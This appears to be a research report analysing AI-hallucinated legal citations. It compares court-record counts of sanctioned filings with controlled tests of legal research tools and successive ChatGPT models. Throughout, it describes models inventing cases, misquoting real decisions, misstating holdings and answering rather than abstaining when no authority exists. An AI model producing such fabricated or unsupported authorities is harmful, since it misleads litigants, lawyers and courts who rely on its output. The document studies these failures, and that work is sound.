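Liu and colleagues found 17 small human mistakes in the original briefs when they reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms. Seven were misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Three were wrong volume numbers, two were wrong pages, and five were inaccurate quotations. One quotation had "jurisdiction over all" instead of "jurisdiction of all".

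The 17 errors came from 13 of the 245 briefs, or about 5%. The true share must be higher, because the data set contains only excerpts from each brief and the review covered only errors that GPT-5 had flagged as non-existent citations, mismatched names or false quotations. Lawyers also misread cases, but the review did not cover those errors.

A wrong volume number can lead to an unrelated case, which looks the same as a mismatched name, but the intended case exists and a search for its name will usually find it. None of the 17 errors was an invented case. However, the old briefs also contained three citations that Liu and colleagues could not confirm, including "Ellis v. State, 353 S.E.2 19 (Ga. 1987)", and they left open whether those cases exist.

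Courts sometimes conclude that an error was human. Filevine dropped nine of its initial 103 federal cases involving lawyers because the court had found no AI hallucination. Most of the nine involved a misquotation or an accidental misattribution. In most of Charlotin's US lawyer entries, though, AI use is only "Implied", so some of the errors could be human, most likely among the false quotations and misrepresentations. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) notes that judges have long dealt with both, but that AI has changed the volume.

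Human error could explain some of the growth in recorded cases if judges who used to ignore a wrong word in a quotation now suspect AI and write about the mistake. It can't explain all of the growth unless lawyers suddenly became much more careless.

### Working back from decisions to drafts

Suppose 1,000 filings contain a fabricated case and another 1,000 contain a misrepresentation. Opponents and courts notice 80% of the fabricated cases and 10% of the misrepresentations, and judges write about every error that anyone notices. The record will contain 800 decisions about fabricated cases and 100 about misrepresentations, so fabricated cases will look eight times as common even though the two errors are equally common in the filings.

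The same calculation can also run backward, from the errors courts caught to the errors in filings. Among the 50 January entries, 47 had fabricated material and 17 had misrepresentations, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. If courts caught both types at the same rate, fabrications would be 2.8 times as common as misrepresentations in filings. If courts caught fabrications at eight times the rate, misrepresentations would be almost three times as common as fabrications (8 / 2.8). Nobody has measured either detection rate in court. GPT-5's recall figures aren't a good substitute, because Liu and colleagues told it to check everything, while opposing lawyers often read selectively.

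This calculation treats the two errors as separate, but the January entries suggest that courts find most misrepresentations in filings that also have a fabrication. Suppose instead that 1,000 filings contain both errors and another 1,000 contain only a misrepresentation. In the first group, courts notice the fabrication in 800 filings, read the rest of those filings closely, and find the misrepresentation in 400 of them. They notice neither error in the other 200. In the second group, they notice the misrepresentation in 100 filings.

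| | In the filings | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with a fabrication | 1,000 | 800 |
| Filings with a misrepresentation | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share of those misrepresentations that accompany a fabrication | 50% | 80% |

Misrepresentations are twice as common as fabrications in these filings, but the record makes fabrications look 1.6 times as common. It also overstates how often the two occur together. A researcher using only the record could wrongly conclude that a filing without fake cases is unlikely to misrepresent real ones.

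The mix of recorded errors can also change without any change in the models. If more filers look up their citations before filing, they will remove invented cases but leave most misrepresentations. In the eight-to-one example, halving the filings with fabricated cases would reduce the recorded ratio to four to one, and misrepresentations would rise from 11% to 20% of the total. Legal research tools that take their cases from a database could have a similar effect, since a filing can still cite a real case for the wrong point.

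Filers can even turn one type of error into another. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. The quotations became misrepresentations, and searching the cited decision for the exact words would no longer expose them.

The January entries are better evidence of how filers check citations than of how reliable models are. At least 46 of the 50 record a fabricated case, the kind of error that a lookup in a good database can usually expose. Most of these filers therefore didn't look up their citations, couldn't, or ignored what they found. Their filings show that models were still inventing cases at the time, but not whether this was the models' most common error. The list has no category for wrong pincites, so their absence from the table isn't evidence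 of how often models produce them.

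## What controlled tests of legal answers measure

In a controlled test, researchers choose the questions and check every answer. They know how many answers they tested, and they count errors that no opponent or judge would have noticed. Tests of legal answers have produced error rates from 17% to 88%, and later papers often cite these figures alongside court cases. However, the rates measure very different things, and none of them is the share of citations that a model invents.

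### Questions about random federal cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the trial courts) and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about them. The models had to answer from memory.

Nine of the 14 kinds of question that Dahl and colleagues asked had answers they could look up, such as who wrote an opinion or whether it affirmed the lower court. On these, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, PaLM 2 72% and Llama 2 88%. The other five kinds, such as what a case's central holding was, had no answer key, so the researchers asked each question twice and counted an error when the answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, but this method doesn't count mistakes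 that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

The averages depend heavily on the mix of questions. When asked which court had decided a Supreme Court case, GPT-4 made no errors, because the citation in the question named a reporter that publishes only Supreme Court decisions. For trial court cases, where the reporter only narrows the answer to 94 courts, GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time.

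One task asked the model whether a case exists. The main test used only real cases, so every error was a denial that a real case existed, the opposite of what ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. Another task gave the model a case's name and asked for its citation, so a wrong answer would be a fabricated citation if someone filed it. GPT-4's error rate on this task was between 27% and 73%, depending on the level of court and whether the prompt included examples.

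Even so, GPT-4 may have invented citations less often for lawyers than it did in this test. The researchers chose the cases, and many were obscure. When a lawyer asks for support for an argument, the model can cite a famous case instead. For the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions, error rates dropped sharply for every model except Llama 2. This advantage is smaller for an argument as narrow as the one in *Mata*, because there may be no famous case that supports it.

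Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with a false premise, such as one about a dissent the judge never wrote. Llama 2 had the highest error rate on ordinary questions but accepted the false premise only 2% of the time. It often answered, wrongly, that the case or the judge did not exist. The researchers counted this as rejecting the premise, so the same kind of answer that raised its error rate on ordinary questions lowered it on this test.

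### Legal research tools with retrieval

Legal publishers offered retrieval as the solution. Their tools search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools for hallucinations: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company, Thomson Reuters.

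The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. The questions included bar exam problems, areas where courts disagree, recent changes in the law, false premises and simple facts about cases. The researchers put them to the tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

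An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations for their key points. The last column of this table excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
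| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave fewer complete answers, so hallucinations made up nearly half of them. Someone who gets a refusal has nothing to file, so the rate among complete answers, in the last column, is a closer measure of the risk of relying on an answer.

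Answer length also affects the comparison. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's tool had more opportunities to make at least one mistake. At the same error rate per word, the Lexis+ AI figure would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap.

The errors differ from most of those in the court record. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also stated that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. None of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues list involves an invented case, although one involves an invented paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Most of the ten would be misrepresentations if they appeared in a filing.

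LexisNexis could still defend its advertising in a narrow sense, because its citations linked to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned a real decision by someone else, which is not a "hallucination" if the term means an invented case.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test.

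### Newer models, with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) took most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues but measured errors per claim. Each model answered 100 legal questions and two follow-ups to each, which another model asked. The study sampled up to five claims with citations from each answer, or at most 1,500 per model. An AI judge then searched the web for each source and marked a claim as hallucinated if any detail of the citation was wrong or if the source did not fully support the claim.

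At default settings without search, the rate on legal questions ranged from 34% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 77% for the small GPT-5-nano. Web search lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 33%, but GPT-5.2's rate was slightly higher with search, at 36%. Search made much more difference on questions about scientific research, where it cut Opus 4.5's rate from 84% to 30%.

The grading rules may partly explain why search helped so little in law. Models were told to give pincites, and the judge had to reject any citation if it could not verify every detail. Free copies of court decisions often lack page numbers, so the judge may have rejected some correct pincites whether or not the model had searched. Fan and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human graders on 97% of references and 88% of content, but they measured this on answers about scientific research.

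Error rates on legal questions also rose in later turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since the same false citations often reappeared. A test that asks each question once would not measure this increase, but lawyers may ask repeatedly, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata* when he kept asking ChatGPT for more cases.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models, released between February and June 2026. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 questions about US law, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free case database. An answer passed only if it contained every required point and all its links led to the authorities it named.

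Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing on 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. The average question had more than nine required points, and an answer that left out even one failed, so a failed answer did not necessarily contain a hallucination. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 85%.

Search doesn't help every model. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) scored 33 models on Thai court cases. A search tool improved the scores of 27 and lowered those of the other six.

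Demir's multiple-choice test checks whether models answer "none of these" when no suitable authority is listed. It uses 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a larger collection of court opinion excerpts that each cite a case. For each passage, the model has to choose the holding for which the court cited the case. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a holding in 38% of those items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 86%.

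The six text-generating models rarely made the opposite mistake. Each answered "none of these" less than 8% of the time when the correct holding was among the options. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was more cautious. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but it also rejected 26% of the items that had a correct answer.

The six text-generating models were mostly small and cheap. Demir ran them with little or no reasoning and let them answer only with the letter of an option. A leading model with time to reason and a database to search might do much better. Every option was a real holding, so no model could invent a case. The test therefore measures how readily a model answers when it should abstain, which is one cause of fabricated citations, but it does not measure how often a model fabricates them.

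### Percentages of different things

These are the headline results, expressed as error rates.

| Test | The percentage is a share of | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Questions about a given case | A wrong fact | 58% to 88% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers | Any false statement, or a source that does not support the answer | 17% to 33% |
| Fan and colleagues, legal questions | Claims with a citation | Any wrong detail in the citation, or incomplete support | 33% to 77% |
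| Demir | Items with no correct holding | Choosing a holding anyway | 38% to 86% |
| Drozdov and colleagues, with search | Answers | Any missing point or bad link | 57% to 87% |

Two of these tests produced a figure of 33% from largely the same pool of questions. Westlaw's tool had at least one error in 33% of its answers, while 33% of the claims by Opus 4.5 with web search were wrong. If every answer contained five claims and errors were independent, a 33% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 86% of answers (1 − 0.67⁵). Under the same assumptions, if 33% of answers contained an error, only about 8% of claims would be wrong. Even after this conversion, the two results aren't comparable, because Fan and colleagues counted a claim as wrong if its pincite was wrong.

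The error rate depends heavily on whether answers or sources are counted, even within one test. Averaged over the 13 models in Drozdov and colleagues' test, 27.2% of answers with search passed, so about 73% failed. The failures include 4.3% of all answers that contained every required point but had a bad source. This means about 14% of the answers with every required point had a bad source (4.3 / 31.5). The models cited about seven sources per answer on average, so if source errors are independent, roughly 2% of the sources in these answers were bad.

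All three figures (73%, 14% and 2%) describe the same models on the same questions. The 2% figure is the closest to a per-citation error rate, but it includes dead links to real cases and leaves out answers that also lacked a required point, whose sources may have been worse. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) uses another unit, classifying errors in the steps of a longer task, such as misremembering an earlier turn.

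These tests also count errors other than invented authorities. On research questions, 29.6% of the claims by Opus 4.5 with search were hallucinated. The reference was wrong for 7.0% of claims, and the source did not support the content of 29.5%. Nearly all the hallucinated claims therefore had a content problem, and most had a correct reference. Fan and colleagues found the same general pattern across subjects. The court record has the opposite pattern, with a fabrication in at least 46 of 50 entries from January 2026.

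None of these figures can be used as *e*, the chance that an AI-assisted draft contains at least one hallucinated authority. Using the 58% for GPT-4 means assuming that a brief is like a single question about a random case, and counting mistakes that rarely matter in a filing, such as naming the wrong author of an opinion. Counting invented citations in drafted documents, as Liu and colleagues did for eight ChatGPT versions, is more suitable.

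### How test questions differ from what filers ask

Researchers have good reasons to choose difficult questions, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. Fan and colleagues looked for subjects that depend on obscure information, and Drozdov and colleagues used new sets of facts so that models could not rely on memorized answers. Filers often ask models for something more routine. In *Dec*, for example, the invented cases supported a standard of review that neither side disputed.

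It can be hard to predict which questions an AI tool will get wrong. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on questions with a false premise, even though the researchers had included those questions because they were a known weakness of language models.

How often a model chooses a wrong holding in Demir's test also depends on the mix of questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose one in 38% of the items that offered no correct holding and in about 10% of the others, a figure calculated from the published scores. The correct holding was missing from 31% of the items, so the model chose a wrong one in nearly 19% overall. If it had been missing from only 5%, the total would have been about 11%. Nobody knows how often filers ask for authority that does not exist, though lawyers with weak arguments presumably do so more often.

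Someone with legal training has usually tidied up the questions in a test, which makes them easier to answer than real ones. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that test scores are therefore an upper limit on how well models work for pro se litigants, people who represent themselves in court. These litigants may leave out the fact that decides the case, bury it in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. They account for most of the recorded cases of fabricated citations.

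Lou and Shin tested three older OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They added typing errors to the questions or surrounded them with irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. They present the experiment as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it. They scored only whether each answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models invented more legal authorities or simply chose the wrong option.

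The tests ask clear questions about difficult matters, while a pro se litigant may ask a confused question about a simple one. The confused wording probably makes errors more likely, but the simpler subject could make them less likely. The error rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than in the tests, and it probably differs between lawyers and pro se litigants.

### Does the authority support the claim?

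Taranukhin and Shwartz argue for a different definition of error, under which a legal claim needs a "warrant", meaning an authority that exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. An answer that presents a dissenting opinion as binding law, for example, has no warrant, even though the opinion is real. The definition would cover only claims that could change what someone does, such as a claim about a filing deadline.

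They also want to score how a system responds when it lacks a warrant. It might answer part of the question, ask for a missing fact, correct a false premise or decline. A system that refused every question would avoid false claims but score badly on this second measure. Dahl and colleagues, by contrast, counted every refusal as free of error.

To try out the idea, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions. One answer to each question stated a general rule without addressing whether it fitted the facts. All six of these answers passed checks that the source existed and was relevant, but five lacked a warrant. The measures can therefore give different results, but this test doesn't measure how often they do, because the researchers wrote the answers themselves and chose questions designed to expose the difference.

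There is better evidence that dates matter. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited law that has since changed. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's social security payment. The law at the time did not include siblings among the heirs, but the current version does. A model that read the current text cited the correct section but gave the wrong answer. None of the 53 legal tests that Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed graded models on which version of a law they used.

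The effect on scores was fairly small. On a ten-point scale, models lost 0.25 points when they read the current text of an amended law, and 0.79 when a court had relied on a law that legislators had since repealed. The Thai figures also concern statutes, so they don't indicate how often US case law goes out of date, but the same problem arises there. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test to abortion law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. That answer would have been correct in a 2021 brief, so anyone who rechecks old filings has to use the law in force on the filing date.

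Judging answers by warrant would widen the gap between test results and court records. Only two of the 50 January entries on Charlotin's list involved outdated law, and the list has no separate category for the wrong jurisdiction or legal status. A real case from the wrong state usually just looks like a weak argument, though judges sometimes notice such errors. In *Perez-Castillo*, for example, the brief presented other courts' decisions as Seventh Circuit cases.

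A single rate of unwarranted claims would therefore include many errors that almost never appear in the record. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend separate scores for each kind of failure. With these, researchers could more easily compare the score for whether cited sources exist with recorded fabrications, and the score for whether sources support the claims with recorded misrepresentations. They would still need the detection rate for each type of error and a test in which models draft filings.

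One objection is that lawyers disagree about what a case supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label disputed questions "unsettled" and penalize only an answer that treats them as settled. They would also accept an argument for changing the law if it is clearly marked as such and discloses the authority against it. That allowance is essential for court filings, whose authors are supposed to argue for one side.

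Another objection is the expert time required. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first set of 250 questions would take experts 125 to 250 hours, while checking whether a case exists takes only a lookup. They concede that their proposal would matter less if it rarely changed the assessment of a system. Magesh and colleagues' results suggest that it would change some assessments, because a check for invented cases would have missed all ten of the Westlaw errors they list.

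## Whether newer models invent fewer citations

Very few court decisions record which model invented the fake cases, so researchers can't sort most of the record by version. The best evidence about versions comes from an experiment in which researchers gave the same drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models. The error rates they measured followed a quite different trend from the number of recorded cases.

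### AI tools named in the record

Only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries on Charlotin's list in October 2026 named an AI tool. Vaquill counted the named tools, as Pfefferkorn had done a year earlier with fewer cases. The rows overlap because some lawyers used several tools.

| Tool | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 (34 cases with a named tool) | Vaquill, October 2026 (117 entries with a named tool) |
|---|---|---|
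| ChatGPT or a GPT model | 18 (53%) | About 57 (49%) |
| Claude | 5 (15%) | 14 (12%) |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 (12%) | 6 (5%) |
| Gemini | 3 (9%) | 5 (4%) |
| Perplexity | 1 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Products sold to lawyers | Up to 11 (32%) | 30 to 40 (26% to 34%) |

ChatGPT's share was about half both times, although OpenAI replaced the default model several times in between. The label "ChatGPT" covers models from the one that invented *Varghese* in 2023 to those people used in 2026, so sorting the entries by tool barely separates old models from new ones.

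The shares also depend on how many people use each product. Suppose lawyers write 800 briefs with one product and 200 with another, and 2% of the first group and 4% of the second contain an invented case. The first product will account for 16 faulty briefs and the second for eight, even though the second has twice the error rate.

A tool's name usually gets into the record because a judge asks for an explanation and the filer gives one. Some lawyers may find it less embarrassing to blame a Westlaw product than a free chatbot, which would inflate the share of legal products among the named tools. The named tools also come from a shrinking minority of cases, 30% in Pfefferkorn's count and 20% in Vaquill's.

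### *United States v. Farris* and the delay before a decision

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, shows how text from a legal research product can reach a court. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, represented a man appealing his sentence in a drug case. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, then filed it under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which first led the judges to suspect that AI had been used.

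The judges also found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them, though all three sources were real. According to the brief, the court had reversed a heavier sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that sentence. False quotations and misrepresentations of real sources are the errors one would expect from a tool that takes its cases from a database.

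The judges warned that such risks remain even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues. Those tests, run in the spring of 2024, covered a different Westlaw product. Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and the judges did not identify its language model in the opinion.

The dates in *Farris* also show why the date of a decision is a poor guide to which model drafted the filing. Howe must have produced the brief between August 2025 and February 23, 2026, when the court ordered him to explain it. The decision came on April 3, between six weeks and eight months after the brief was written. Between August and April, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and, on March 3, GPT-5.3 Instant. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company was retiring GPT-5.6 and rolling out GPT-6.2.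 A monthly count of decisions therefore includes filings drafted with several generations of models, most of them already out of date.

### Eight ChatGPT models and 92 drafting requests

Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by generating the documents themselves. They gave eight models, from two versions of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests to draft a legal document. Each model had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which makes it a likely choice for pro se litigants and many lawyers. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them against CourtListener and Westlaw.

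The count included only fabricated citations, not false quotations or misrepresentations. It gives an error rate per citation, which none of the tests of legal answers provided.

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, released in August 2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which is more than five times the rate of the best GPT-4o version but about a quarter of GPT-3.5's.

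Even 1.23% is probably high by human standards. Liu and colleagues noticed only three wrong volume numbers among well over 1,000 citations in their excerpts from briefs written before 2022.

The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o version is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues tested it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results to see how much the difference varies, and reported a p-value of 0.001. With about 1,000 citations per model, I roughly calculate that the gap of 5.3 percentage points is about six standard errors, where two is a common threshold for statistical significance. Fabrications may cluster in certain documents, which makes the results less certain, but even if clustering tripled the variance, the gap would still be about 3.6 standard errors.

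Comparing with the best of the earlier models exaggerates the rise a little, because the lowest of several measured rates is usually partly due to luck.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. Half of the real cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other sources, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of all the models but had the lowest fabrication rate, so citing obscure cases can't be the whole reason why GPT-5.1 did worse.

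### How closely the test resembles real use

Liu and colleagues worked backward from filings already known to contain AI hallucinations to requests that could have produced them. One request is for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay the court's filing fee. The request contains a numbered list of her finances and arguments, and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

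Starting from failed filings probably overstates the error rates for AI drafting in general, because it leaves out lawyers' easy requests, which produced clean briefs. It is less likely to explain the rise after 2024. Most of the faulty filings known at the time were from 2025, when GPT-4o was the free default for much of the year. If the selection favored requests that had caused a particular model to make errors, GPT-4o should have had the highest error rate, but it had the lowest.

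The 92 requests may also cover fewer than 92 separate legal problems. The two examples Liu and colleagues published concern the same plaintiff and the same kind of objection, with different details about her finances.

Requests from pro se litigants are often much less orderly than the numbered list of relevant facts used in the test, and Lou and Shin think it plausible that models hallucinate more in response. The measured rates could therefore be too low for these users, even though the choice of filings pushes the rates up.

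Web search matters more than the wording, since a model that finds a case online can copy its citation. Liu and colleagues don't mention a search tool when they describe this experiment, although they list every tool they gave their citation checkers. A chart in the May 2026 version of their paper labels the models with names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Developers use these names to reach fixed versions through OpenAI's programming interface, where a model can search only if the developer adds a search tool. The models therefore almost certainly wrote without searching the web.

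People using ChatGPT in a browser may get better results, because the product can search without being asked. The test is therefore good evidence of how reliably the models remember case law, but weaker evidence of what free users received in late 2025. It did not cover paid models, other companies' chatbots or legal research products, which together account for about half of the named tools in the record.

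### From citations to documents

A court sees a whole document, so the share of drafts with at least one fabricated citation is more useful than the share of citations that are fabricated. Eight models each answered 92 requests, producing 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations. If errors are independent, the share of drafts with at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − 0.0123)^11, or about 13%, for the best GPT-4o version and 1 − (1 − 0.0657)^11, or about 53%, for GPT-5.1.

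The average of 11 does not show the growth in citations per document. If, hypothetically, GPT-4o had cited eight cases per draft and GPT-5.1 had cited 16, the shares would be about 9% and 66%.

Errors are probably not independent, however. A request for support on a point that no case supports may lead a model to invent several cases at once, while a request about a well-settled rule may produce none. Clustering leaves the total number of fabrications unchanged but packs them into fewer documents:

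share of drafts with a fabrication = (citations per draft × per-citation error rate) / average number of fabrications in a faulty draft

The court record gives some idea of the average number of fabrications in a filing that has any. The 47 entries from January 2026 with fabricated material listed 92 fabrications, or about two each. The 57 Canadian decisions that identified the fictitious cases averaged about 3.7 each. If errors were independent, a GPT-5.1 draft with 11 citations and at least one fabrication would average only about 1.4.

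| Assumption, with 11 citations per draft | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 13% | 53% |
| Faulty drafts average 2 fabrications | 7% | 36% |
| Faulty drafts average 3.7 fabrications | 4% | 20% |
| Every citation in a faulty draft is fabricated | 1% | 7% |

The averages from the record may be too high for this purpose, because a filing with several invented cases is easier to catch than a filing with one, and because they may come from longer documents. GPT-5.1's true share of faulty drafts on these requests is therefore probably between 20% and 53%. On any of these assumptions, GPT-5.1 produces at least four times as many faulty drafts as the best GPT-4o version.

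### Models released since November 2025

Liu and colleagues' series ends with GPT-5.1, which is now several generations old. No one appears to have repeated the drafting test with later models, but other results suggest that some of them fabricate less.

OpenAI tests its own models for false claims on questions about medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reported that the model's hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than earlier models' when it used the web, and 19.7% lower when it relied on memory. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT‑5.3 Instant. The new model became the default for all ChatGPT users that day.

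Combining the 19.7% and 52.5% reductions gives a drop of about 62% (1 − 0.803 × 0.475). If GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate fell by the same proportion, it would be about 2.5%, still twice that of the best GPT-4o version. At that rate, about 24% of drafts with 11 independent citations would contain at least one fabrication.

OpenAI also used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The improvements on these were smaller, at 9.6% without the web for GPT-5.3 Instant and then 37.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. These conversations more closely resemble Liu and colleagues' requests, which also came from known failures. Applying both reductions to GPT-5.1 would give a fabrication rate of about 3.7%, and about 34% of drafts would contain a fabrication.

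These are rough projections. OpenAI counted false claims of every kind, and a model could become better at stating drug doses without becoming better at remembering case citations. The 52.5% figure is also a reduction in the number of false claims. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter, and a shorter answer contains fewer claims, so the error rate per claim may have fallen by less than 52.5%.

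There is a direct count of invented authorities for some of the newest models, but it concerns Thai statutes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked whether the sections that models cited from memory exist:

| Model | Cited sections that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |

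The best of these rates are far below anything in Liu and colleagues' test, partly because the sections of a code are numbered in sequence. A wrong section number therefore usually still belongs to a real section, whereas a wrong volume and page in a case reporter often matches no case. The best models also cited many real sections that the court had not relied on. Even with a search tool, only 39% to 61% of the sections they cited were ones the court had used. Some of the others were relevant, but a check for invented sections can't separate those from the irrelevant ones.

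All five models are recent, but GLM 5.3 Flash still invented about one section in seven. It is a small model whose weights anyone can download, and it also scored much lower than the others on the legal questions. Whether newer models invent fewer authorities therefore depends on which new models people use. Someone who drafts with a cheap or free model in 2026 may be worse off than someone who used the best GPT-4o version in 2024.

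Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models from the first half of 2026 on US law, with search tools, and found that roughly 2% of the sources in otherwise complete answers were bad. That figure includes dead links to real cases, so the rate of invented cases was presumably lower. Given this and OpenAI's results, the rate for leading models with search has likely fallen below GPT-5.1's 6.57%. How far it has fallen for free users who ask for a complete brief is still unknown.

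### The test and the record side by side

The next table shows the test results for the free default models alongside Vaquill's count of US lawyer entries by decision date.

| Year | Default free ChatGPT model | Citations fabricated in the test | US lawyer entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | About 25% (November version) | 4 |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5, then GPT-4o from May | About 25%, then 1.23% for the August version | 14 |
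| 2025 | GPT-4o, then GPT-5 from August and GPT-5.1 from November | 6.57% for GPT-5.1 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 12 | Later models, including GPT-5.5 Instant from May | Not tested | 361 |

In 2024 the rate of invented citations in the test fell to a twentieth of its earlier level, but the number of recorded cases involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If the number of cases depended on the models' rate, it should have fallen within a year or so. GPT-5.1 can't explain the rise, because OpenAI released it on November 13, 2025, and few lawyers could have used it to draft a brief, filed the brief and received a decision before the end of the year. Most of the increase must have come from wider use of AI, closer checking, more reporting or tools outside the test.

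Recorded US cases grew about 4.8-fold from 2024 to 2026 even after adjusting for the rise in AI-flagged filings, so growth in AI use explains only part of the increase. Liu and colleagues' rates could in principle be used to estimate how much of the remaining growth came from the models, but the estimate depends on which model produced the filings behind the 2024 decisions.

These estimates assume that the 2026 decisions concern GPT-5.1 drafts and that errors are independent. If the 2024 decisions concern GPT-3.5 drafts, the share of drafts with a fabrication fell from about 96% to 53%. The combined effect of the other factors (how often filers miss errors, how often anyone notices them and how often they reach a list) must then have grown almost ninefold (4.8 / 0.55). If the 2024 decisions instead concern drafts by the best GPT-4o version, the share rose from 13% to 53%, and the combined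 effect of the other factors grew by only about a sixth.

The first version is closer to the truth for free users, because GPT-3.5 was their default until May 2024 and courts issue decisions months after lawyers draft the filings. But many lawyers paid for better models or used other products. Unless each entry gives the model's version, the same two trends are consistent with either a large increase in detection and reporting or almost none.

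Charlotin attributes the 2026 decline largely to better models and tools. The timing is consistent with that explanation but gives it little support. His worldwide count was already falling in the second quarter, too early for GPT-5.5 Instant, released on May 5, to have had much effect on decisions. The much lower count since October fits that release date better, but it could also reflect a backlog of cases that Charlotin has yet to add.

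### Two readings of the same trends

Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is not correcting itself, despite common predictions that better models would stop inventing cases and that well-publicized sanctions would make lawyers careful. In a blog post, they write more cautiously that the fabrication rates of free and low-cost models are "likely not improving". Demir cites their test as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models, and adds that 1,264 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list in October 2026 were from that year.

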